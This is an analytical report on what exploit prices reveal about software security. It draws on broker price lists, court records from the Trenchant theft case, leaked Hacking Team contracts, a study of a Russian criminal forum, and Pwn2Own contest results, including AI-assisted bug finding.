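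The wording of the offers also changed. Zerodium's $1 million offer of 2015 and $2 million offer of 2019, which people often cite as evidence that the price of an iPhone exploit doubled, had different requirements. The 2019 figure was for a zero-click chain, whereas the 2015 rules let the victim visit a web page, which Zerodium's later lists would class as one-click. In September 2019 the company offered $1 million for a one-click iPhone chain with persistence. The advertised price for the easiest attack that the 2015 rules accepted was therefore the same after four years of Apple's work.

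Zerodium's prices for Chrome exploits are also hard to compare over time. It raised its offer from $80,000 to $150,000 in 2017, and by January 2019 it was paying up to $500,000, according to G5 Cyber Security's *Zerodium Raises Zero-Day Payout Ceiling to $2M*. Reports of both prices describe the item as remote code execution, which lets an attacker run code on a device remotely. TrendAI describes the $500,000 as the price of a full chain. If the 2017 price covered only the browser attack and the 2019 price also covered a sandbox escape, some of the increase paid for an extra exploit.

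After that, Zerodium's Chrome price stayed at $500,000 through its last known list, and the company changed only its mobile prices in September 2019. Zapparoli Manzoni called Chrome a hard target in the same month that Bekrar called iPhone exploits plentiful, so there seems to have been no similar glut of Chrome exploits. But the only increase in Chrome's price since then comes from comparing different brokers. Crowdfense offers $1.5 million for a desktop chain, three times Zerodium's figure, and that gap may reflect only how much each broker's customers can spend.

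### What else moves an advertised price

Zerodium said on its programme page that payouts depended on the software's "popularity and security level" and the quality of the exploit, and that the payout ranges it listed were for information only.

Growing demand has very probably contributed to the rise in phone exploit prices. Enterprise Times' *Android zero day exploits are worth up to US$2,500,000* (2019) counted six kinds of mobile attack worth $1 million or more on Zerodium's September 2019 list, but only one for desktops and servers, a zero-click attack on Windows worth up to $1 million. The article took the gap as a sign that people's use of technology was changing. In early 2026, TrendAI found that Crowdfense's list still offered $1 million for a zero-click Windows chain, while its iPhone price was at least two and a half times Zerodium's 2019 figure. Phones have probably hardened more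 than Windows since 2019, and buyers have probably also come to care more about phones, but the lists don't show how much each change contributed.

TrendAI's survey is most useful for its information on low-priced exploits. Crowdfense offers $100,000 for remote code execution on a Cisco or Fortinet device, and $50,000 for home routers from makers such as D-Link and Netgear. These edge devices sit between a private network and the internet. A buyer could get 50 to 70 corporate firewall exploits for the price of one iPhone exploit chain. TrendAI says edge device exploits are underpriced relative to the access they provide, and that this is why cost-conscious state-sponsored spies prefer them. One such device, Ivanti Connect Secure, has about 33,000 installations in use, and attackers ran four major campaigns against it within 18 months.

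With enough competing sellers, an exploit's price reflects the cost of the work rather than the value of the access. Weak defences would therefore produce low prices even for valuable targets, so "underpriced" is probably the wrong word. TrendAI's figures still matter for assessing harm. A firewall exploit won't open one person's phone, but it may lead to an organisation's files and passwords, which are often enough for a spy agency that finds iPhone exploits too expensive.

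### Hardening or demand

The argument that rising exploit prices reflect better security rests on exploits becoming scarcer. Dmitri Alperovich, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told Dark Reading that iPhone exploits were expensive because so few existed, and that finding them had become a full-time job for dedicated people. 9to5Mac, following TechCrunch, attributed Crowdfense's 2024 price increase to better defences and faster patching at companies such as Apple and Google. ForkLog cites the same faster patching as a reason Zerodium's business faded. Both can be true, since an exploit with a shorter life is riskier to hold and harder to replace. But because faster patching can either raise a broker's prices or hurt its business, it is weak support for reading any single price as a sign of better security.

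Brokers' statements, most plainly Operation Zero's, support the view that rising demand explains the higher prices. Bekrar has supported both interpretations. In 2020 he said that a spike in supply meant a product's security was decreasing. He added that nobody could judge a system's overall security from its bounty price alone, though he considered the price a very strong indicator.

The rise in prices over the decade is better evidence of hardening than any one increase, because prices raised only by demand should have fallen again as new teams entered the market. That happened to one-click iPhone chains in 2019 and 2020, but Crowdfense now offers well above the prices of that time, and it again offers more for iPhone exploits than for Android ones. So some of the increase is probably due to hardening. How much depends on how quickly new teams can learn to develop exploits, which price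 lists don't record.

A single higher advertised price is weak evidence that security has improved. It shows that a broker is willing to advertise that sum, perhaps because its customers will pay it or because it wants researchers to get in touch. Outsiders can't treat the figure as a ceiling or a floor on actual prices without knowing who tried for the money and who received it. Zerodium's $1 million offer of 2015 is better evidence than Operation Zero's $20 million offer because Zerodium announced how many teams had collected.

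## Prices actually paid, in court records and criminal forums

A completed sale is better evidence than an advertised price because a buyer has committed money. A broker's list gives a bid, the most a buyer says it would pay, while a forum advert gives an asking price, the amount a seller hopes to get. If both are sincere and the goods are the same, the asking price should not be far below the bid, because the seller could go to the bidder and get more.

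PT Security's *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) describes an advert dated 27 April 2026 for an exploit chain against iOS 26.4.1. The seller claimed that the chain starts in Safari or iMessage, escapes the sandbox, bypasses pointer authentication and works 95% of the time. The price was $17,000 for exclusive rights, or $900 to $3,000 for a shared copy. Crowdfense was offering $5 million to $7 million for iPhone chains, roughly 300 to 400 times the exclusive price. A buyer could have resold a working chain at an enormous profit, so this one most likely does not exist or does much less than the seller claims. PT Security does not vouch for the claims. The advert therefore sets no reliable ceiling, in Schechter's sense, on the cost of breaking a current iPhone.

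### The Trenchant contracts

The best documented sales are of stolen exploits. Peter Williams worked for Trenchant, the part of the US defence contractor L3Harris that makes exploits, and became its general manager in 2024. L3Harris created Trenchant by buying Dowd's company, Azimuth Security, and another firm in 2018. Between 2022 and 2025, Williams stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker, which the US Treasury later named as Operation Zero. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

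Court documents give prices for three of the eight items, according to Kim Zetter's Zero Day article *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. Williams agreed to sell the first for about $240,000 in 2022, another for $2 million in December 2023, and the last for $500,000 in June 2025. The eight contracts totaled a little over $4 million, so the other five items averaged roughly $250,000 each. He received about $1.3 million.

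Much of the gap between those two totals arises because the broker paid in instalments. It made a first payment once it had confirmed that the code worked, and promised the rest if the code kept working. The last contract provided for $300,000 at the start and two later payments of $100,000. In one case Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month, which gives a price for the upkeep that Dowd described. FBI agents confronted him in August 2025, before the final instalment was due. The $4 million is therefore the most he could have earned under the contracts, and a seller who was not caught might have collected more than the $1.3 million.

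The $2 million contract is a rare chance to compare a broker's advertised prices with one it agreed to. Prosecutors wrote that the sum "was consistent with a public bug bounty" that the buyer had advertised in September 2023, and Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* matched this to a post in which Operation Zero offered between $200,000 and $20 million for mobile exploits. The contract was therefore within the advertised range, at a tenth of the maximum. It is not publicly known whether the $2 million was for an iPhone exploit, because prosecutors have never disclosed which products the eight items targeted, as Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* points out.

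Williams's prices are also a poor guide to what the exploits cost to develop, because he did not pay for the work. Trenchant's own valuation would be more useful, but the public figures are unreliable. Williams told the FBI that two of the items, including the one he had sold for $240,000, were together worth about $35 million, and prosecutors asked for that amount in restitution. The court ordered $10 million for Trenchant and L3Harris, on top of $1.3 million from the plea agreement, according to Zero Day. It had cancelled the hearing at which the companies were to argue for their losses, so the $10 million is not a tested valuation either. Even so, both figures are far above the prices Williams got. Trenchant could sell a tool to several allied governments over a period of years, while Williams was selling stolen code anonymously. He also discovered that a South Korean broker was using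 code he had sold, which suggests that his buyer was reselling it.

The case also casts doubt on whether the highest public offers came from independent bidders. When the Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero's owner, it also sanctioned an exploit broker called Advance Security Solutions, whose operator it accused of assisting him. This broker appears to be the United Arab Emirates company that offered $20 million in August 2025. If so, the two $20 million offers came from people who were already working together.

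### San Bernardino and the leaked contracts

In 2016 the FBI used a tool made by Azimuth to unlock the iPhone of Syed Rizwan Farook, who carried out a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an anonymous compilation, puts the payment at $900,000, citing 2021 reporting by the Washington Post. The compilation is useful mainly as a guide to other sources because it contains errors. For example, it dates Williams's sentence to the month of his guilty plea and lists leaked contracts as court-confirmed sales.

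If the figure is right, the FBI paid nearly twice the $500,000 that Zerodium had listed for a remote iPhone attack a few months earlier. But the FBI's task was easier in one respect, because it already had the phone and only needed to get past the passcode on one model, the iPhone 5C. The urgency of a terrorism investigation probably raised the price.

The leaked contracts come mostly from Hacking Team, a company that sold spyware to governments and lost its internal files to a hacker in 2015. The compilation takes its figures from Vlad Tsyrklevich's analysis of those files. Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian researcher, sold Hacking Team three Adobe Flash exploits, for $45,000 in 2013, $40,000 in 2014 and $39,000 in 2015. This is unusually good price data because the buyer, the seller and the type of product stayed the same. All three sales were non-exclusive, and the buyer again paid in stages.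 The price fell 13% in two years, although a regular customer may have negotiated better terms.

Hacking Team's files also show how far sellers came down from their asking prices. An Adobe Reader exploit listed at $100,000 sold for $80,500, about 20% less, and a Windows privilege escalation exploit listed at $150,000 sold for $95,000, about 37% less. Both sellers were professionals who expected to deal with the same buyer again.

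A single exploit can have several prices. The compilation cites Charlie Miller's account of trying to sell a Linux kernel flaw to US government agencies. One offered $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, but eventually paid $50,000 without that condition.

Governments also buy finished spyware. On a 2016 price list from the Israeli company NSO Group, which the compilation also reproduces, a customer paid $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones or Android phones, or $115,000 per phone. Another hundred targets cost $800,000, which brought the average down to under $18,000. Some customers paid much more than these list prices, but the list shows how a vendor can spread the cost of an expensive exploit chain over many victims. A defender who doubles the cost of building the chain may add little to the cost of reaching one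 more phone.

### A Russian criminal market

Criminal forums offer more prices, though for cheaper goods. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, studied a Russian forum that he calls RuMarket to protect his anonymity. Its administrators admitted only people who could show activity in affiliated hacking forums. Allodi spent about six months building an identity with that history, which required some Russian. He could then read the forum's adverts, prices and discussions dating from July 2010 to April 2017.

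Many criminal forums consist largely of people cheating one another, so he checked whether goods really changed hands on this one. Its moderators punished cheats, and most sellers used its escrow service, in which a third party guarantees the deal. The forum's traders included sellers of tools that security companies had linked to major attacks, such as the exploit kit Blackhole and the malware Zeus. The moderators also blocked one seller who wanted $3,000 for a Windows exploit, because a partial version was already public.

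Allodi searched for adverts that gave a flaw's CVE number (its identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) so that he could look up the flaw's age and severity. He excluded sellers whom the forum had banned or reported as cheats. This left 89 exploits for 57 flaws in Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle software, sold in 38 packages. When a package held several exploits, he divided its price equally among them.

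Allodi reports a median exploit price of about $2,000, with prices ranging from $150 to $8,000. These are asking prices, though there is evidence of real trade on the forum. The exploits are n-days, since a flaw with a CVE number is normally public already. Half of the standalone exploits reached the forum within 75 days of the flaw's disclosure. The prices therefore measure the cost of attacking people who have not updated, and a company that has just hardened its newest release cannot expect the prices to change.

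In Allodi's simplest model, an exploit twice as old sold for about 20% less, but the drop varied widely by software. In his fullest model, doubling an exploit's age cut the price by about 60% for Oracle's Java and about 5% for Microsoft products, and made almost no difference for Adobe's. The analysis covers only 39 exploits. Five are for Java, one priced at $5,000 and the other four at an estimated $25 each. The evidence for the steep drop in Java prices is therefore weak, and the evidence that prices generally fall with age is only a little stronger.

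The number of exploits on sale is a better sign of hardening than their prices. New listings for Java exploits fell sharply after 2013, just after Oracle had tightened Java's default security settings and as the major browsers began blocking plug-ins. Most sellers stopped offering them, probably because an exploit that browsers block reaches too few victims to be worth the work. Prices might have risen if attacks on Java had become harder but stayed as valuable to criminals.

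Allodi then compared the forum with records from the security company Symantec of exploits used in mass attacks. Of 78 exploits that had been on sale for at least a year, attackers had used 66. For flaws of equal severity, doubling the price of a package roughly halved the odds that its exploits would appear in attacks, while doubling the number of replies to the advert roughly doubled them. This fits the stopping rule in the first section and is rare evidence that a price tracks harm.

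However, criminals may discuss an exploit more because attacks using it are already succeeding, and Allodi claims only a correlation. Only 12 of the 78 exploits went unused, so a few cases could change the result. Symantec's data mainly covers mass attacks on consumer computers, so an expensive exploit that a buyer used quietly against a few people would count as unused.

### Publication without a fix

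A sharp fall in an exploit's price usually follows a patch, but a low price doesn't always mean that the vendor has fixed the flaw. In a lawsuit filed on 7 July 2026, Magnet Forensics, a Canadian company that sells phone-hacking tools to police and other government customers, complains of a loss of value for a different reason. It accuses a former exploit engineer, Mario Del Gaudio, of passing its work on a flaw in Apple's A12 and A13 chips to a Spanish competitor, Paradigm Shift. On 18 June, Paradigm Shift published a detailed article on what Magnet says is essentially the same flaw, with code demonstrating it, according to 9to5Mac.

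Magnet argues that the article drew Apple's attention to the flaw and created a risk that Apple would fix it, which sharply reduces the tool's value to customers (Antipov, 2026, *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть*). The flaw is in the boot ROM, the first code the chip runs when the phone starts. That code is read-only, so affected phones will remain vulnerable for life, according to Cult of Mac. Apple may still be able to limit what an attacker can do after using the flaw, and competitors can now build on the published method, either of which would hurt Magnet's business.

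The court has not ruled on these claims, and Magnet has reason to describe its loss as large because it wants compensation. Paradigm Shift removed the article after Magnet sued, according to MacRumors' *Lawsuit Filed After Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Hit With New Unpatchable* (2026). The complaint's reasoning still matters when prices are used to measure security. Publishing an exploit without a patch lowers its price but makes security worse, because the phones stay as weak as before and other attackers need less work to break them.

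### Paid prices beside advertised ones

The table compares four sales with the closest advertised price. The first four figures in each price column come from *Confirmed Historical Prices*, and the last row comes from Zero Day.

 The last row is a signed contract and not a completed sale, because Williams may never have received the full sum.

| Item | Price | Closest advertised maximum | Price as a share of it |
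|---|---|---|---|
| Windows privilege escalation, 2014, exclusive | $95,000 | $50,000 (Zerodium, 2015) | 190% |
| Adobe Reader exploit, 2014–15, exclusive | $80,500 | $80,000 (Zerodium, 2015) | 101% |
| Flash exploit, 2015, non-exclusive | $39,000 | $80,000 (Zerodium, 2015) | 49% |
| Tool for the San Bernardino iPhone, 2016 | $900,000 | $500,000 (Zerodium, 2015) | 180% |
| Trenchant item, December 2023 | $2 million | $20 million (Operation Zero, 2023) | 10% |

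According to the compilation, which gives no source, brokers have historically paid 30% to 70% of their advertised maximums. Only one of these five prices falls in that range. The comparisons are rough because Zerodium published its list after some of the sales, its Flash price included a sandbox escape, and the FBI bought a different kind of attack from the one Zerodium wanted. Still, they don't support using a fixed discount to convert advertised prices into real ones.

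The sample is also tiny. Apart from the Trenchant case, the compilation's section on confirmed sales gives prices for only nine sales of particular exploits or chains, six of them to Hacking Team. Most of its roughly 150 entries are other things, such as brokers' offers or contracts for complete spyware systems.

The compilation is not a random sample either. Its prices became public because someone stole the goods, hacked the buyer or talked to a journalist. It leaves out sellers and agencies that kept their deals secret, and they probably handle the most expensive exploits, so the public record is likely to understate prices at the top of the market. The compilation includes a zero-click iMessage attack that a contractor sold for use by the United Arab Emirates, but it has no price for that deal. People quote the advertised price of this type of exploit most often, but there is no confirmed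 sale price to compare it with.

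## Pwn2Own and other hacking contests

Pwn2Own is a contest in which security researchers attack fully updated phones, browsers and other products in front of judges, and win cash if they get in. It began in 2007 at a security conference in Vancouver, where Dino Dai Zovi won $10,000 for an exploit that broke into a MacBook through its Safari browser. The Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that buys vulnerabilities and reports them to vendors, runs the contest. It announces the prizes beforehand and publishes the result of each attempt, so outsiders can see who tried for the money and who won it, which they can't learn from a broker's price list. Contests are therefore the closest thing in practice to Schechter's public reward, but a year without a win does not prove that a product has become harder to break.

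### From registration to payment

The Zero Day Initiative's rules for its October 2026 event in Cork, Ireland, require entrants to register in advance, name their targets and document their exploits. If several people enter against one target, a random draw decides the order. Each entrant gets three ten-minute tries, all within half an hour. The exploit must run the entrant's own code or retrieve information that is normally inaccessible. It must also escape the sandbox if there is one, unless the category's rules differ.

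The first successful attack on a target earns the full prize. The rules allow the organiser to close the target at that point, but it usually lets the remaining entrants continue for less money. The Zero Day Initiative's official results, in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) and the posts that followed it, list five successful attacks that gave an ordinary Windows 11 user higher privileges. They earned $30,000, $15,000, $15,000, $7,500 and $7,500, an average of half the advertised prize. Entrants don't know their place in the draw while they are building their exploits, so they can expect to earn less than the advertised prize.

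An entry earns less if it is a "collision", meaning the vendor or the organiser already knows about the bug. On the first day in Cork, three teams broke the Samsung Galaxy S26 with four bugs each. According to Origo's *Rájárt a rúd a Samsung Galaxy S26-ra* (2026), Samsung already knew about three of the bugs in the first chain, three in the second and one in the third. The teams received $31,250, $15,750 and $11,000, while the first prize was $50,000. Samsung therefore knew about 7 of the 12 bugs (fewer if the chains shared some), and the phone was still vulnerable to them because fixes lagged behind discovery.

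Pwn2Own's organiser passes every bug to the vendor, which has 90 days to release a fix before the details become public (Infosecurity Magazine, *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One*, 2026).

Time on stage doesn't show how much effort an exploit took to build. Xakep's *Исследователи заработали больше миллиона долларов и раскрыли 73 уязвимости на Pwn2Own Ireland* (2025) reports that one team broke a QNAP storage device in one second, but the team had done the work beforehand. With three tries, an exploit that works half the time has a probability of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, of succeeding at least once. An entrant can therefore skip much of the reliability work that Dowd described, and a contest entry may cost much less to build than a commercial exploit for the same phone.

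### Where wins fell and where they rose

Contestants often hacked Safari and Firefox in Pwn2Own's early years. Nobody hacked Chrome at the contest in 2009, 2010 or 2011, even though Google added $20,000 to the prize in 2011, but contestants succeeded in 2012. In March 2024 one researcher, Manfred Paul, hacked Chrome, Edge, Safari and Firefox at a single event. Contestants hacked the iPhone in 2010 for a $15,000 prize and again in several later years, most recently in 2018.

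The table below gives the on-stage attempts, wins, withdrawals and first prize for the 2025 and 2026 events. The Berlin figures for 2026 come from the organiser's schedule and result posts. thenote.app's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025), a summary of an organiser's post, records a Firefox win by Paul. Xakep reports that two teams broke the Galaxy S25 in Ireland in 2025. SecurityWeek put the largest awards there at $100,000, so nobody can have won the $300,000 on offer for the iPhone 16 or the Pixel 9. Dotekománie's *Hackeři prolomili Pixel 10 a odnesli si přes 560 tisíc dolarů* (2026) gives the counts for the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26. TecnoAndroid's *Samsung Galaxy S26 violato due volte al Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026) names the iPhone 17 as a target but lists phone attempts only on the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26. A dash means these accounts give no figure.

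| Event | Target | Attempts | Wins | Withdrawals | First prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, May 2025 | Firefox | – | at least 1 | – | $50,000 |
| Ireland, Oct 2025 | iPhone 16, remote | – | 0 | – | $300,000 |
| Ireland, Oct 2025 | Pixel 9, remote | – | 0 | – | $300,000 |
| Ireland, Oct 2025 | Galaxy S25, remote | – | at least 2 | – | $50,000 |
| Ireland, Oct 2025 | WhatsApp, zero-click | 0 | 0 | 1 | $1M |
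| Berlin, May 2026 | Chrome | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Berlin, May 2026 | Edge, sandbox escape | 1 | 1 | 0 | $175,000 |
| Berlin, May 2026 | Safari, renderer only | 1 | 0 | 1 | $75,000 |
| Berlin, May 2026 | Firefox, renderer only | 1 | 0 | 2 | $50,000 |
| Ireland, Oct 2026 | iPhone 17, remote | none listed | 0 | – | $300,000 |
| Ireland, Oct 2026 | Pixel 10, remote | 4 | 3 | – | $300,000 |
| Ireland, Oct 2026 | Galaxy S26, remote | 7 | 7 | – | $50,000 |

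Wins against browsers fell and wins against Android phones rose. The best sign that browsers are hard to attack comes from comparing targets within one event, where the judges, rules and date are the same. Entrants registered 49 attacks in Berlin in 2026 and withdrew five. Six of the 49 targeted browsers, and entrants withdrew three of those. Counting collisions, one of the three remaining browser attempts worked, compared with 35 of 41 attempts against everything else. If browser attempts had the same 85% chance as the rest, one win or none in three would happen only about 6% of the time. Three attempts is a tiny sample, though, and at least one outside event, described below, interfered with the Firefox entries.

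Chrome's empty row is weaker evidence of security than it appears, because Edge uses the same open-source core and Orange Tsai of the Taiwanese company DEVCORE escaped Edge's sandbox with four logic bugs. The bugs may all be in code that Microsoft added, in which case they would not threaten Chrome, but the results don't show whether they are.

### Who was allowed to come, and who chose to

Pwn2Own payouts depend on who competes as well as on how secure the products are. Teams from the Chinese companies Tencent and Qihoo 360 dominated the contest in 2016 and 2017. In 2018 the Chinese government stopped its researchers from taking part in foreign contests, and payouts at the Vancouver event dropped from $833,000 to $267,000. The products can't have become that much harder to hack in a year, so most of the drop must have come from the missing teams.

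The missing Chinese teams soon had their own contest, the Tianfu Cup, which opened in Chengdu in November 2018 with many of the same targets. A Qihoo 360 researcher won its top prize of $200,000 for taking over an iPhone X through Safari. Nobody broke Chrome at Pwn2Own Vancouver from 2018 to 2020, but Chinese teams broke it at the Tianfu Cup in 2019 and 2020. They also broke the iPhone there in 2020 and 2021, after the last successful attack on it at Pwn2Own. Anyone who followed only Pwn2Own would have overestimated how much the security of both products had improved.

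Pwn2Own gives vendors a deadline to fix the bugs used to win, but the contest in Chengdu may also have given a state working exploits. Within about two months of the 2018 Chengdu contest, attackers were using an exploit chain nearly identical to the winning one against Uyghur phone users. It was among the five iPhone chains that Google disclosed in August 2019. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required vendors to report newly discovered flaws to a government ministry within two days.

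Pwn2Own still restricts who can enter. Its current rules bar residents of countries under US embargo or sanctions, and a company may register only once.

Skilled people also choose not to enter. Google had sponsored Pwn2Own but withdrew in 2012 because the rules at the time let winners keep part of their method secret from the vendor. It held its own contest, Pwnium, in the same city in the same week and required complete exploits. Two researchers each won $60,000 there for breaking Chrome. VUPEN, the company Bekrar ran before he founded Zerodium, broke Chrome at Pwn2Own. Bekrar said he would not share the technique with Google even for $1 million because he wanted to keep it for his customers. Chrome had survived three earlier contests but was broken three times that week because the prizes had grown and a commercial exploit company had decided that the publicity was worth using an exploit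 chain, not because Google had made the browser weaker.

In 2015 Google replaced Pwnium with rewards that researchers could claim all year, partly because anyone who found a good exploit chain had a reason to hold it back until the next contest. Many wins at one contest can therefore reflect work accumulated over many months.

### Targets, prizes and patches

The organiser's choice of targets also affects the record. In 2016 it left out Firefox, which it considered too easy, to concentrate on browsers that had made serious security improvements in the past year. Firefox therefore had no losses that year. The contest added USB attacks on locked phones in 2025, but Childs (2026) noted in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* that nobody entered one.

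What counts as a win has changed too. Pwn2Own Berlin accepts "renderer-only" attacks on some browsers, which take over the page-drawing process without escaping the sandbox. Such a win would get an attacker past only the first barrier in the iPhone example at the start of the report, but a count of Safari's defeats since 2007 would give it the same weight as a full break from an earlier contest. A failed renderer-only attempt, though, is more informative than a failed full attempt, because the task was smaller. The failure and the withdrawal against Safari in 2026 were both renderer-only attempts, for which Childs (2026) had just announced a higher prize in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*.

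Prizes reflect the organiser's opinion of how hard a target is. Security.NL's *Pwn2Own biedt 300.000 dollar voor hack WhatsApp, iPhone en Google Pixel* reports that the organiser pays less for the Galaxy because the phone is an easier target. Citing the $300,000 Pixel prize and the $50,000 Galaxy prize as evidence that Pixels are safer would therefore be circular. The entries are independent evidence. Seven teams or individuals attacked the Galaxy and all succeeded, while only four attacked the Pixel, even though its prize was six times as large. Researchers who could break either phone would presumably choose the Pixel, so the Galaxy very probably costs less to break.

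A patch released just before the event can also cancel an entry. A researcher who calls himself ggwhyp had a full chain for Firefox on Windows but failed to get a place at the 2026 Berlin contest, so he reported it to Mozilla, which fixed the flaws in Firefox 150.0.3 in the week of the contest. Childs told Security Point Break, in *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026), that the fix had eliminated other Firefox entries. The organiser's results record two Firefox withdrawals and one failure, but not which of them the patch caused.

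The patch was real progress for Firefox users because it removed flaws that attackers could have used. But it is weak evidence that Firefox had become harder to attack in general, because it fixed particular bugs that several teams had found at once, and a team with a different bug could still have won. A vendor that wanted a clean result could also time its updates for the week of the contest every year.

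### AI tools and a queue for places

AI entered Pwn2Own first as a target. The 2025 Berlin event added an AI category, which produced 7 of the event's 28 zero-days (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*). By May 2026 the contest had four AI categories, covering databases, coding agents, programs that run AI models on the user's own computer, and Nvidia software.

In 2026, Childs told Security Point Break that submissions to the Zero Day Initiative's whole programme had risen 450% in a year. He blamed AI for the extra contest entries, saying researchers used it both to find bugs and to write the documents needed to register. Nearly 100 entries arrived in the 72 hours before registration closed on 7 May. For the first time in the contest's 19 years, the organiser turned away people who had working exploits.

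Estimates of how many people Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 turned away are less reliable. A count of more than 150 comes from community tracking that Security Point Break did not verify. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) says one group had 86 vulnerabilities ready in products such as PyTorch, Docker and Nvidia's software. It also says the organiser closed registration early, on 7 May, but that date was the deadline announced in March.

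Satoki Tsuji, who competed for the Japanese company Ikotas Labs, also wrote that AI had caused a mass discovery of zero-days. Like Childs, he was describing volume, and neither account shows how much of any winning exploit an AI tool wrote. Part of the surge came from the new targets, which Childs had expected to attract many entries.

For the next event, in Cork, Childs announced a cap of 80 entries. Entrants needed lifetime earnings of at least $15,000 from the programme, though the organiser could give up to ten places to newcomers. Most contestants are now people with a record of selling to this one buyer. A newcomer with an excellent iPhone exploit chain could be left out without outsiders knowing the chain existed.

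The number of bugs has risen at both Pwn2Own Berlin and Pwn2Own Ireland. Berlin paid $1,078,750 for 28 zero-days in 2025 and, as Childs reported, $1,298,250 for 47 in 2026. Ireland paid $1,024,750 for 73 in 2025 (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025*) and $1,262,000 for 98 in 2026 (Heute, *Hacker knacken Handys und kassieren 1,2 Millionen*). The average payment per bug fell by about 28% in Berlin and 8% in Ireland. The mix of targets also changed, more entries shared each prize, and the attackers had better tools, so the lower payments don't necessarily mean that the software became weaker.

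Collisions suggest that many contestants were finding the same bugs. In Berlin, four entries against Anthropic's coding tools worked on stage, but each involved a bug that somebody else had already found. One explanation is that few easy bugs are left, which would be good news for the vendor. Another is that everyone is running similar AI tools that miss the same bugs. Childs has remarked that advanced researchers still find bugs AI code reviews miss, which points towards the second explanation.

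### The $1 million WhatsApp prize

In 2024 Pwn2Own Ireland offered up to $300,000 for a zero-click attack that runs code through WhatsApp, but nobody demonstrated one. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, became a sponsor the next year. On 31 July 2025 the organiser raised the prize to $1 million, the largest single prize in the contest's history (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Returns to Ireland with a One Million Dollar WhatsApp Target*). According to SecurityWeek, the organiser also offered up to $500,000 for a one-click version and $150,000 for taking over an account without any action from the victim.

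A researcher called Eugene, from Team Z3, registered for the $1 million attack and had a slot on 23 October, but did not appear. SecurityWeek reported that the organiser first blamed delayed flights, then said the team had withdrawn because it did not feel its research was ready to show in public. Team Z3 disclosed its findings privately instead. WhatsApp said it had received two low-risk issues, neither of which allowed an attacker to run code. Paganini's *Summoning Team won Master of Pwn as Pwn2Own Ireland Rewards $1,024,750* reports that Eugene can't give his side because he signed a non-disclosure agreement.

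Public accounts disagree on how close he came to a working exploit. In July 2026 Childs wrote that the contest had come "close to seeing a functioning exploit". If WhatsApp described the two issues correctly, the contest had not come close. Meta benefits if people believe its app held up, and the organiser benefits if they believe a spectacular exploit nearly appeared. Because of the agreement, outsiders can't determine which account is right.

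An unclaimed reward sets a floor in Schechter's sense only if capable people tried to win it. This one had a single known entrant, whose slot came only twelve weeks after the announcement. A team that began work in August would have had to find and finish a zero-click chain by October, so the prize mainly tested whether anyone who already had a chain would give it up for $1 million.

A team with a zero-click WhatsApp exploit had good reasons not to show it at Pwn2Own. Winning means handing the bugs to Meta, which ends all other sales. Three non-exclusive sales at $600,000 each would bring in $1.8 million and leave the team with the exploit, and Crowdfense was advertising at least three times the prize for attacks on messaging apps. Security.NL points out that spyware makers have used zero-click attacks on WhatsApp in the past, so it is plausible that a stock of such attacks is being kept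 out of public contests.

The episode is weak evidence that a WhatsApp zero-click chain cost more than $1 million to buy through a public contest in October 2025, and almost no evidence of what such a chain cost to build. For 2026 the organiser cut the offer to $300,000, and TecnoAndroid's rundown of the three days in Cork lists no attempts on WhatsApp. Over three years the prize rose more than threefold and then returned to where it started, which does not show whether WhatsApp's defences had changed.

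### How much a win or an empty slot is worth

A win is strong evidence that an attack existed on the day of the contest and that its owners would accept the prize for it. In October 2026 three teams broke a fully updated Pixel 10 and received $300,000, $150,000 and, according to KultureGeek's *Pwn2Own*, $112,500. Each prize is a ceiling in Schechter's sense, but only for a buyer the sellers were willing to deal with and only for the kind of attack the rules allow. "Remote" attacks in the rules include those through a web page that the victim opens or a radio link such as Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, so a winning attack may require the attacker to be nearby. It also need not survive a restart.

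Three teams accepted contest prizes for Pixel exploits even though the broker Crowdfense advertises $5 million for an Android chain, nearly 17 times the contest's first prize. Perhaps their exploits fell short of what Crowdfense wants, or they refused to sell to governments, or they valued the publicity. It is also possible that few sellers receive close to $5 million.

Childs wrote that attackers went on to exploit the bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, that were shown in Berlin in 2025. Criminals or spies would not necessarily find a use for the hack of a blood-pressure monitor, which was one of the 51 successes in 63 attempts in Cork.

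A failed attempt usually means that a team built an exploit but could not get it to work within the contest's time limit, which a real attacker does not face. On the first day of the Cork contest, the only attempt on the Pixel 10 failed. If the other three teams had not tried, the official record would have shown that the phone withstood attack.

An empty slot is even weaker evidence that a phone has hardened. Suppose ten teams in the world can break the phone, and each has only a 5% chance of taking its exploit to a contest because agencies pay more. The chance that nobody comes is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If hardening halves the number of capable teams, the chance becomes 0.95⁵, or about 77%. An empty slot is likely in both cases, so it should raise the odds that the phone has hardened by a factor of only about 1.3.

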